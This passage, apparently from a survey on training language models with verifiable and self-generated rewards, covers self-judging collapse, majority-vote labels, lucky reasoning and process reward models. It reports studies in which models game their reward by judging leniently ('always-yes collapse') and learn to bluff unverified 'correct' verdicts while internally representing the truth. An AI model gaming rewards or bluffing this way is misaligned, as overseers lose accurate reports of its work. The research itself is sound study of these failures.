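Self-judging can fail even faster. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, using the same weights to write responses and to judge them. They measured accuracy on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit or a forbidden word, but did not use that program in training. After 400 steps, accuracy had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%.

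The researchers call this failure "always-yes collapse" because the model comes to accept almost every response on every item. They give two causes. First, the model tends to be overconfident about the responses it finds easiest to write, which is premise 2 of the argument against self-verification. Second, the model uses the same weights to write and to judge, so training can raise the reward by making the judgements more lenient.

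A model trained on its own verdicts can increase its reward by judging more leniently instead of by producing better responses. Suppose 60% of its responses are good, and it accepts 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. If accepted responses earn a reward of 1 and rejected ones earn 0, its average reward is 0.62. Raising the share of good responses to 70% increases the reward to 0.69. Leaving the responses unchanged but accepting 40% of the bad ones increases it to 0.70. An update based only on this reward therefore doesn't favour better responses over more lenient judgements.

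Dash and colleagues ran another experiment that helps to separate the two causes. They trained a copy of the model while using the original as a separate judge. After 200 steps the copy scored 73.8%, almost exactly its starting score. A judge with the same blind spots as the writer therefore didn't help, but it did little harm. This suggests that the shared weights caused most of the collapse, although the runs differed in length.

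To stabilise training, the researchers added three things:

- The model gives several verdicts on each item, which reduces random error.
- It also trains as a judge, on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses. It labels those responses itself, and only when its verdicts mostly agree.
- A penalty discourages "yes" verdicts on items that received at least one "yes" in responses that did not pass the whole checklist.

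In 100-step runs, the labelled examples and the penalty raised accuracy to 74.8%, and a weaker penalty raised it to 75.6%. Adding the model's recent responses brought it to 76.3%, and using eight verdicts per item instead of three brought it to 77.0%. With the stabilisers, accuracy therefore rose by about 3 points instead of falling sharply. Using stronger models as outside judges raised accuracy to 84–85%, though over 500 steps. The stabilised method also needs labels from outside the model, and a 100-step run can't show whether it would still be stable at 400.

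IFEval tests instruction following, not mathematics. Most of its requirements concern the form of a response, and a model that miscounts words may still check an equation well. He et al. tried self-judging on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Checking an expression takes a single calculation, although finding the right one can take many attempts. The model's verdicts became less accurate around step 200 and then recovered, while its true accuracy on the puzzles kept rising. An instruction-tuned model improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two judging prompts, while the version without instruction tuning improved with only one of them.

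The contrast fits the earlier finding that models gain more from checking when a task has a simple check they know how to do. The two studies also used different models and training methods, which may have contributed to the different results.

### Why wrong votes can cancel out

The strongest defence of majority voting starts from the fact that reinforcement learning adds up the gradients from a batch of problems and makes one update to weights that all the problems share. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) estimates that with 64 to 128 problems in a batch, a problem's own gradient causes less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label on the pens problem would therefore barely affect how the model answers it. Such a label matters only if wrong labels on many problems push the weights in the same direction.

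Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into two parts:

G_vote = (1 − shrinkage) · G_true + E

G_true is the update that an answer key would have produced from the same responses. Shrinkage is the share of that update that the vote fails to deliver, and E is whatever points at right angles to it. The length of E divided by the length of G_true is the misdirection. The cosine of the angle between the two updates, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions, is then

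cos = (1 − shrinkage) / √((1 − shrinkage)² + misdirection²)

Shrinkage makes the step shorter, much like a lower learning rate. Only misdirection changes where the step leads.

Suppose each correct label in a batch of 100 problems would push the weights one unit east, so G_true is 100 units east. Suppose also that 30 labels are wrong, and that each wrong label removes half a unit of the eastward push and adds one unit north or south. The eastward push falls to 85 units, so shrinkage is 0.15. If the direction of each north or south push is random, these pushes mostly cancel and leave a typical error of √30, or about 5.5 units. Misdirection is then 0.055, and the update is less than 4 degrees off course. If all 30 wrong labels push north, the error is 30 units, misdirection is 0.3, and the update is 19 degrees off course.

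A larger batch helps only in the random case. With 10,000 problems and the same share of wrong labels, the random errors leave the update about 0.4 degrees off, but the aligned errors still leave it 19 degrees off. The general formula is

misdirection² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

where ε is the share of wrong labels, B is the number of problems in the batch, and s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the errors and of the true gradients. The most important terms are ρ_e and ρ_g, which measure how closely the errors and the true gradients align from one problem to another. Wilson and colleagues call this alignment coherence. In the example, ρ_g is 1, and ρ_e is 0 for random errors and 1 for aligned ones. When ρ_e is 0, misdirection shrinks towards zero as the batch grows, however many labels are wrong. When ρ_e is above 0, misdirection levels off at ε(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g),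 and a larger batch can't remove it.

### How closely votes follow the true answers

To measure this in real models, the researchers stored a compressed gradient for every response, so they could compute the update any reward would have produced from the same responses. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the true gradients had an average alignment of 0.022 on problems where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The errors from majority voting had an alignment of 0.0004 or less, about the same as gradients from a random reward. Even an alignment of 0.022 is enough for the true gradient to dominate once a batch contains a few dozen problems.

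Across five models from the Qwen and Llama families, the estimated cosine between the expected majority-vote and true-answer updates was between 1.00 and 1.01. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1. In one batch, the majority-vote update increased the estimated chance of a correct answer on 82% of the 76 problems where the majority answer was wrong.

Wilson and colleagues then flipped some true labels at random and others by a shared rule, which marked the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect responses right. The table gives the estimated cosine with the true update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

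| Share of labels flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The update still points in the right direction when 30% of labels are flipped at random, but it points slightly away from that direction when the length rule flips about the same share. This agrees with the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, in which random errors mostly delayed learning while some systematic errors ruined it.

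The same measure helps explain why confidence rewards do worse than votes. Confidence rewards favour confident responses on every problem, so their errors align. On the same model, self-certainty had a cosine of 0.90, or 0.97 after the researchers controlled for response length. On two instruction-tuned Llama models, the cosine was below 0.8 even with that control.

Training on majority votes can also correct wrong majority answers on problems outside the training set, which sharpening alone does not predict. Of 134 hard MATH problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, 13 of the 66 (20%) had a correct one, compared with the 7% that would change through resampling alone. Only 3 of the 68 correct majority answers became wrong.

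### Where the defence stops

Wilson and colleagues' result compares only single updates from the same weights. Over many updates, the two kinds of training can still produce different models, and here they did. On a standard set of 500 MATH problems, the model's majority answer over 64 attempts was right 74.7% of the time before training. After 20 steps, majority-vote training had raised this to 77.2%, and training on true answers had raised it to 84.5%. The gap was much smaller for single attempts, whose accuracy rose 23.7 points with majority-vote training and 26.2 points with true answers. Majority-vote training therefore mostly made individual attempts match the majority answer the model already gave, while training on true answers also made the majority answer more accurate.

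In a separate test at step 10, doubling the batch did not close the gap, so random error within each update probably doesn't explain it. The gap may arise partly because errors accumulate across updates. Over nine steps, the errors had an average cosine similarity of 0.03 with one another, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the true gradients. The errors therefore point only weakly in the same direction, but they could add up over a long run.

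The runs lasted only 26 steps, and the researchers did not analyse the phase after step 15, when the uncertainty in the model's outputs rose sharply. With 256 problems per step, the model saw about 6,700 problems. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 problems per step, so their model's accuracy on DAPO peaked after roughly 6,400 to 9,600 problems. The models and data differ, but the later study may have stopped at about the point where accuracy starts to fall. It shows why majority voting works early on but provides little evidence about whether it keeps working with longer training.

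Batch size may explain some of the disagreement. Shafayat et al. used batches of sixteen problems, fewer than the few dozen at which the true signal starts to dominate, so their individual updates would have contained more error. He et al. also found that very small batches made the collapse come sooner.

The studies also seem to disagree about fixed labels. Wilson and colleagues took their model at step 20 and labelled its responses with the original model's majority answers. These labels were almost as accurate as fresh ones (33% correct, compared with 35%) but produced only 63% of the true update, compared with 98% for fresh labels. Shafayat and colleagues had found fixed labels stable and about as effective as fresh ones. Both results can hold, since fixed labels remove the incentive to give one answer to everything, but the model learns less from them per step as it changes.

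### When errors line up

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied how a highly coherent error, such as answering 0 to every question, grows in a tiny model that multiplies single digits. Their verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each of 64 problems. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the total number of accepted wrong answers fixed.

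Before training, about 13% of the model's accepted responses were wrong. Training reduced this to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, the error rate after training averaged 16% and ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs. In a control model with separate weights for each problem, sharing the wrong answer made almost no difference.

The reason is that each problem where the verifier accepts a wrong answer raises that answer's probability, and each problem where the verifier rejects it lowers that probability. In a simplified version of their theory, a shared wrong answer becomes more likely when the share of problems where it is accepted exceeds the model's overall pass rate. That version assumes a fixed verifier, but with majority voting the verifier changes during training, because an answer that becomes more common wins the vote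 on more problems and is then rewarded on those too. Hard problems may be especially vulnerable, since the model's attempts disagree and a common default answer needs few votes to win. That would fit the faster collapse on DAPO, but nobody has yet measured coherence through a full collapse.

We should therefore expect shared errors when the reward favours the same feature in every response, such as confidence, brevity or a particular final answer. We should also expect them when the model judges with the weights it is training, because becoming more lenient raises its reward on every problem at once. Wilson and colleagues add two other sources of shared errors, which are widely shared misconceptions and problems that the model revisits until errors build up. However, training runs by He and colleagues remained stable on small training sets, which suggests that revisiting problems is not always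 harmful.

Errors specific to one problem are much less dangerous than errors the model repeats across problems. A model that computes 9 × 5 as 50 will make that mistake only where 9 × 5 appears, and other problems in the batch will mostly outweigh it. A model that routinely ignores a condition in the question will make similar mistakes on thousands of problems, and its attempts at each one may reach the same wrong answer. The share of wrong labels can be the same in both cases. In Li and colleagues' experiments, corrections to the verifier that removed the same number of errors led to final accuracies up to 38 points apart, depending on whether the model repeated those errors across problems.

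## Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

An accurate answer key removes the wrong labels that come with majority voting, but Attempt B in the pens problem still earns full reward because its two mistakes cancel to give 40. An attempt that reaches the right answer through unsound reasoning is a lucky solution. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the developer wants valid reasoning, rewarding such an attempt is a verifier error, even though the answer check worked as designed.

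Whether the written reasoning is valid is a separate question from whether it produced the answer. A model could compute 40 before writing anything and then write out Attempt A, which would be valid reasoning that didn't produce the answer. The model's answer could also depend on every faulty line of Attempt B. Most of the evidence concerns validity.

### How researchers count lucky solutions

The most direct way to find wrong reasoning behind right answers is to have experts read the solutions. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) recruited 13 judges with experience of olympiad mathematics to grade 5,062 proofs by six language models. Pairs of judges independently graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If judges make mistakes independently and at the same rate e, then (1 − e)² + e² = 0.904, so e is about 5%. For problems with a definite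 final answer, the judges read only solutions that had reached the correct answer. Requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

Expert graders are expensive, so many studies use a language model instead. GPT-5 agreed with the experts' verdicts in *The Open Proof Corpus* 90.8% of the time. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 between an automatic grader and human experts on basic and advanced problems, but still recommends that humans check individual grades.

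Other graders are much too generous. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick's grades for university-level proofs came to 90.2%, compared with 67.7% for human experts. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that a grader built on o3 gave too much credit to proofs whose structure resembled the marking scheme, and sometimes treated a fatal gap as a minor omission. The grader also made the most errors on o3's own solutions, as premise 2 of the argument against self-verification predicts.

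Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned a grader's verdicts into a measure called CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought. (They are not the Wen and colleagues who ran the experiment with timed raters.) The measure builds on Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts reaches the right answer. Suppose a model makes G attempts at a problem, of which C have the right answer and D have both the right answer and correct reasoning. Then

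Pass@K = 1 − choose(G − C, K) / choose(G, K)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − choose(G − D, K) / choose(G, K)

where choose(n, K) is the number of ways to pick K attempts out of n. If 4 of 10 attempts at the pens problem reach 40 but only 1 is sound, Pass@5 is 1 − 6/252, or 98%, while CoT-Pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 50%.

### Whether RLVR teaches new reasoning

Researchers disagree about what a model learns from an answer check, and much of the disagreement is about Pass@K. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and overtook them. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when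 each had 128 attempts. The original models could already produce the kinds of solution that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions more frequent and narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

Wen, Liu and colleagues reply that many of the correct answers the original models find only after many attempts are lucky. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR, using a model with 8 billion parameters to grade the reasoning. They measured CoT-Pass@K, which requires at least one of K attempts to have both correct reasoning and a correct answer. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the trained model scored higher at every K up to 1,024, even when a solution had to pass all of several gradings to count. The difference was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. However,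 the grader could still favour the trained model if it is consistently biased towards tidy-looking work.

Luck probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues found the same reversal in programming, where a model is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident. They also read the solutions to school-level problems that the models rarely got right. The original model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 of these problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024 the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, but six problems are too few to be conclusive.

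Some of the reversals may not be real. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, retested nine public RLVR models at the usual token limits. Only one showed a statistically supported gain with few attempts and loss with many. That result was narrow, and it did not hold after correcting for the number of comparisons. Token limits also distorted the results, because original models tend to write longer attempts. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, one original model ran out of tokens on 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for its trained version. With a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new problems, two models with 1.5 billion parameters still showed a real reversal, but two with 7 billion did not.

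Where the loss was real, it came from a small minority of problems. One original model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. Accuracy collapsed in this way on between 2% and 3% of the problems that the original models could solve, and the trained models usually repeated a single wrong answer on these problems. Other problems of similar difficulty became several times easier. The trained models failed to recover on most of the collapsed problems even when Yang supplied the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution.

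RLVR can also make new problems solvable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that training only on problems left unsolved in eight attempts raised Pass@256 above the original model's level on difficult benchmarks. These results best fit the view that RLVR mostly makes existing solutions more frequent, but occasionally finds new ones and loses a few old ones.

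### Why sound reasoning might win without being checked

Wen, Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why a reward for answers could improve reasoning:

1. An attempt with correct reasoning reaches the right answer with probability α, and an attempt with incorrect reasoning does so with probability β. Correct reasoning reaches right answers more often, so α is larger than β.
2. If a share s of the attempts reason correctly, the average reward is μ = sα + (1 − s)β.
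3. If σ is the spread of the rewards, the average GRPO advantage is (1 − s)(α − β)/σ for correct reasoning, which is positive, and −s(α − β)/σ for incorrect reasoning, which is negative.
4. Training therefore makes correct reasoning more common, and s rises.

For example, suppose 20% of attempts use correct reasoning, and that correct reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time (α) while incorrect reasoning reaches it 30% of the time (β). The average reward is then 0.42, with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.49, so the average advantage is +0.97 for correct reasoning and −0.24 for incorrect reasoning.

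The researchers acknowledge that α, the chance that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, may not be larger than β, the chance that unsound reasoning does. A model may have picked up a bias in pretraining that happens to give the right answer, and training would then reinforce that bias. If a model has memorised the answer to a problem, its unsound attempts may reach that answer as reliably as its sound ones, removing the difference between α and β that the argument depends on.

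Step 4 can fail even if α is larger than β, because it treats all unsound attempts alike. Their average advantage of −0.24 combines attempts that reach a wrong answer with those that reach the right answer by luck. In this example, a lucky solution has an advantage of +1.18, the same as a sound solution with the right answer.

Moya and colleagues' simplest case, with one question and a separate weight for each response, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose 5% of attempts are sound, 60% are lucky and 35% have the wrong answer. Then α is 100% and β is 60/95, or 63%, so the argument predicts that sound reasoning will spread. But if p_G is the share of sound attempts, p_H the share of lucky ones and p their sum, the gradient changes p_G at a relative rate of

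(1 − p) · (p_G − p_G² − p_H² + p(1 − p))

which here is about −0.03. Lucky solutions start out more common, so they gain more from each update, and sound reasoning at first becomes rarer while the reward rises. With the starting shares of sound and lucky attempts swapped, sound reasoning would spread.

Wen, Liu and colleagues tracked a training run and found that the share of right answers with correct reasoning rose from the first steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning. Checking answers can do little to correct these flaws, because GRPO provides no training signal from a question once every attempt reaches the right answer.

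*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) found that RLVR did not improve reasoning on problems that combine text and images. The share of right answers rose, but only because right answers with inconsistent reasoning became much more frequent. The share of responses with both a right answer and reasoning that supported it stayed the same.

### Miracle steps and rubric rewards

For *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), four annotators read solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model whose training checked only its answers. They sorted the solutions that reached correct answers through faulty reasoning into six types.

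| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored conditions | Dividing by x without checking that x is not 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Miracle step | Suddenly writing the correct x = 1003 after confused working | 21 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting a rule for every n | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to give the right area | 18 |
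| Error that doesn't affect the answer | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Attempt B reaches the right answer by numerical coincidence. These faults are not equally serious. Someone who divides by x without checking that it is nonzero may have a correct method and a gap in the write-up, whereas a miracle step leaves out the reasoning altogether.

Stronger models also produce lucky solutions. The researchers chose 32 problems that the small model had sometimes answered correctly, but only by luck. They found unsound reasoning in 4 of 29 solutions by GPT-5, 8 of 27 by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 by Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 by o4-mini. The problems were chosen because they are prone to lucky solutions, and newer models have since replaced all four, so these rates are a poor guide to how often current models get lucky on ordinary problems.

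To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the small model answer problems without any working. Its 64 most likely answers included the right one for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83% of the problems on which the model had produced a miracle step, and for 63% of those with other kinds of lucky solution. This suggests that the model sometimes jumps to a memorized answer when its derivation fails, although the researchers note that the evidence is only a correlation.

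They then replaced the answer check with a reward for the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, with criteria such as checking the conditions of an operation or justifying each link between steps. A small reward model was trained to score whole solutions from 0 to 10 against these rubrics. In detecting right answers reached by wrong reasoning, it had an F1 score of 0.69, compared with 0.38 for an existing process reward model. F1 combines the share of such solutions a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

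After training with the rubric reward, the model found at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts for 62.6% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 26.7% after training with the answer check. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and solutions that ignored the conditions of an operation fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the model wrote longer solutions with more room for small slips.

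These are large improvements, but Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the training examples for the reward model and judged the final solutions. The researchers compared its judgements with those of human experts and found good agreement (an F1 score of 0.90) and no bias towards the rubric-trained model. They could not separate the benefit of using rubrics from the benefit of learning from a stronger model. The reward model also stayed fixed during training, so with a longer run the model being trained might learn to produce unsound solutions that the reward model accepts.

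Two other studies found gains from rewarding more than the answer. In *Prioritizing the Best*, ranking the correct solutions to each problem by the quality of their reasoning raised the share with both a right answer and consistent reasoning from 47.4% under ordinary RLVR to 54.7%. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) reports that a model trained with rubrics it wrote itself does better on average than one trained with an answer check alone.

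### Whether the reasoning produced the answer

A rubric can establish that a derivation is valid, but the model may have known the answer before it wrote the derivation. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested for this by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer immediately. Their measure, causal importance of reasoning, is

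CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where p_k is the probability of the model's answer after the first k tokens of reasoning, p_T is the probability after all T tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities match. Suppose a model gives 40 pens a probability of 10% during the first half of its reasoning and 90% from then on. JS is 0.37 for the first half and 0 for the second, so CIR is about 0.18. If the probability is 90% from the start, CIR is 0, however good the reasoning looks.

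A second measure, sufficiency of reasoning, tests whether the reasoning is clear enough for an outsider to follow to an answer. The researchers remove explicit statements of the answer, then check whether another model reaches the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together. Neither measure requires the steps to be valid, so a model that really relied on Attempt B could score well on both.

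RLVR did not reliably improve either the causal importance or the sufficiency of the model's reasoning. Yu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and algorithmic problems. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both ended close to zero, the model had learned to solve the problems but its written reasoning contributed nothing, and a version trained to answer without reasoning did about 5 points better on average.

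This problem has a fairly simple remedy. On eight of the worst tasks, fine-tuning the model on 64 worked explanations before RLVR raised causal importance from about 0.05 to 0.4 and sufficiency from below 0.1 to about 0.65. Adding either causal importance or sufficiency to the reward also improved both measures without lowering accuracy. Rahman and colleagues similarly found that preparation before reinforcement learning affects whether it succeeds. However, these were small models on tasks they could often solve without written reasoning, which is harder to do in advanced mathematics.

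Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, studied the internal activations of a model with 1 billion parameters as it trained on school-level arithmetic. They planted errors in its working and trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect the errors from those activations. The probes were about equally accurate at all 13 stages of training, although the model's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. So the model did not develop a clearer internal signal of error, but with such a small gain in accuracy, there may have been little change to detect.

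### When a reward teaches bluffing

An answer check can also reward a model for a claim it has no grounds for. Suppose a model has to say whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it can supply an input that makes the program fail, and a checker can confirm the failure. But tests cannot prove that a program is correct, so a model rewarded based on tests is rewarded for answering "correct" whenever the tests miss a bug. A model that always answers "correct" is right about every correct program without examining any of them.

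Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when training leads to this behaviour. On a buggy program, bluffing with "correct" pays b for certain. An honest attempt to show the bug pays r if it succeeds, which happens with probability p. In a GRPO group of n responses, k of which bluff, the expected advantages are

A(bluff) = ((n − k)/n) · (b − pr)

A(attempt) = (k/n) · (pr − b)

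Training should therefore favour honest attempts if pr/b is above 1. If r is 1 and p is 70%, a reward (b) of 0.6 for "correct" gives a ratio of 1.17, which favours honesty, while a reward of 0.8 gives 0.875, which favours bluffing.

The researchers tested this on two code models, on school-level mathematics problems where the safe option was "I don't know", and on logic puzzles about whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. They defined collapse as at most 20% honest verdicts where bluffing was possible, and no run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse.

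When the ratio is just below 1, the outcome depends on whether the model improves in time. Bluffing becomes more common at first, but the checker rewards only valid attempts, so p rises during training and can push the ratio above 1. On one version of the logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, all four runs recovered and ended 68–85% honest. In a control, honest verdicts earned a random reward with the same average at the start of training, and all four runs collapsed because better attempts earned nothing extra.

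The simple threshold ignores the correct programs in the training data. "Correct" is the right verdict for those, and learning to say it there makes the model say it about buggy programs too. The full condition for honesty to increase at a given step is

p̃r/b > 1 + κ

where p̃ is the success rate on the programs for which the model still gives both verdicts, and κ is the pull from the correct programs. This pull fades once the model has learned to recognise them. With a ratio of 1.25, the code models' honesty fell almost to zero before it started to recover. Paying more for "buggy" avoids the dip but can cause the opposite mistake. At a ratio of 3, the two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct after 100 steps, down from 80% and 74%.

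Bottman and Oblomkov suggest giving a large reward for honest attempts at first, then reducing it once the model's success rate has risen. On a harder version of the logic puzzles, the model stayed at least 67% honest after the reduction, but was at most 47% honest when given the smaller reward from the start.

In the logic experiments, the models that collapsed still represented the truth internally. In ten collapsed models, a probe fitted before training could distinguish the two kinds of puzzle, ranking a random pair correctly 92–99% of the time. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and each code result came from a single run. The researchers also deliberately rewarded unverified claims that they could have checked, and it is still unknown how often ordinary training rewards create the same incentive.

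## Training on checks of single steps

Checking every step could catch the mistakes that cancel out in Attempt B of the pens problem. Developers usually do this with a process reward model, which is trained on steps labeled, for example, "correct" or "incorrect", so what its scores measure depends on where the labels came from.

### Steps marked by people

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared training on feedback about steps with training on feedback about final answers. Annotators saw a GSM8K problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the model's first step that was incorrect or had to be undone to reach the right solution. The researchers labelled the steps before it correct and the rest incorrect, which gave them 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions.

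They then trained a model with 70 billion parameters in several ways and had people check the working behind its right answers.

| What the model learned from | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Its own solutions with right answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then a reward model trained on answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
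| Human-written solutions, then a reward model trained on step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two methods gave similar accuracy, but learning from right answers alone left more flawed reasoning. The size of that difference is uncertain because raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would fall to 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake, and rise to 31.7% if one was enough.

In the last two rows, the reward model both guided the training and helped pick the final solution from 96 attempts. With this setup, the step labels brought no measurable benefit. The reward model trained on answers had apparently learned to judge steps anyway, since its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the final answer internally. They warn that this may not hold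 outside mathematics, where bad steps may more often lead to good results.

For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. The labellers, who knew the right answer but saw no reference solution, marked steps positive, negative or neutral. For most of the data, they stopped at the first negative step. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that ended in a wrong answer but were rated highly by their latest reward model at the time. Only 14% of the labelled solutions reached the right answer, so the data contain few lucky solutions like Attempt B.

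The resulting model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, so ten steps at 95% each give a score of about 60%. The solution it scored highest, out of many written by a version of GPT-4, was correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on whether final answers were correct and 61.3% for majority voting. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both.

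Lightman and colleagues attribute the contrast with the 2022 results mainly to the larger number of labels. They graded the chosen solutions by their final answers and did not train the solver with reinforcement learning, so their study provides good evidence that step labels help select right answers but little evidence about what happens when a model trains against the scores.

In an early phase of the labelling, labellers judged several possible next steps at a time, and the solution continued from one they had approved. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made little progress. Rewarding every correct step could encourage the same padding.

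### Labels that need no annotator

Human labels are expensive, so many developers estimate a step's quality by letting a model finish the solution from that point many times. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) popularised this approach and reported that its labels correlate strongly with human ones. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) gives the formula:

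c = continuations that reach the right answer / all continuations

This is the chance of finishing correctly, which can differ greatly from the step's correctness. The table compares three ways of judging lines from the pens problem, with invented counts for eight continuations.

| Step | Careful person | Continuations that reach 40 | Program that recomputes the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 5 = 45 (Attempt A) | correct | 6 of 8 | correct |
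| 9 × 5 = 50 (Attempts B and C) | incorrect | 2 of 8 | incorrect |
| 50 − 10 = 40 (Attempt B) | incorrect | 8 of 8 | correct |
| 50 − 5 = 45 (Attempt C) | debatable | 0 of 8 | correct |

The unjustified subtraction gets the best score because the model only has to repeat the 40 it just wrote. After "9 × 5 = 50", one continuation might correct the error and another might make a second mistake that cancels it. Two continuations from the sound first step fail because they leave out the missing pens.

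The counts also depend on the model that writes the continuations. A strong model more often reaches the correct answer despite a bad step, and a weak one fails after good steps when the remaining work is hard.

Sampling from every step is slow, so *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* uses a binary search. The method first samples continuations from the middle of a wrong solution. If any of them reaches the correct answer, it treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. For Attempt C, the two lucky continuations would make the search miss the error in "9 × 5 = 50" and mark the subtraction of 5 as the mistake, although that is the only line that accounts for the missing pens correctly.

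An older shortcut compares solutions with one another. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2022) labelled a step in a wrong solution as incorrect if the step's result never appeared in a solution with the right answer. This method would fail here too, because Attempt B reaches 40 by way of 50, so the method would label the same mistake in Attempt C as correct.

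A language model can also judge steps directly. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) trains a model to prefer the best of several candidate next steps over the worst, then repeats the process with the improved model. Such a judge may be reliable on only some kinds of steps. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a language model to label the steps of systems that search for documents before answering. The researchers agreed with 84% of its labels in a sample of 50 trajectories. The paper also measured agreement between these labels and a stronger model's using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning steps. The reasoning steps were judged on whether they added useful information, which is more subjective than correctness, and they made up only a tenth of the comparison.

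Programs give more consistent labels where they can be used. A program can recompute a sum, or it can build a chain of logical steps and insert errors at known positions. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the second method and labels each step by whether it is valid given the steps before it. The step "50 − 5 = 45" could count as valid by that standard, even though it builds on a wrong product. Other methods usually mark every step after the first error as incorrect, according to *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025). Lambert adds that a correctness label may not show whether the model is on the right path. The sum "9 + 5 = 14", for instance, is correct but does not help solve the pens problem.

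### Finding the first error

*ProcessBench* (2024) tests whether a model can find the earliest error in a solution or recognise that there is none. It ignores later steps because their correctness is debatable. The score combines accuracy on flawed solutions, a, with accuracy on sound ones, b:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

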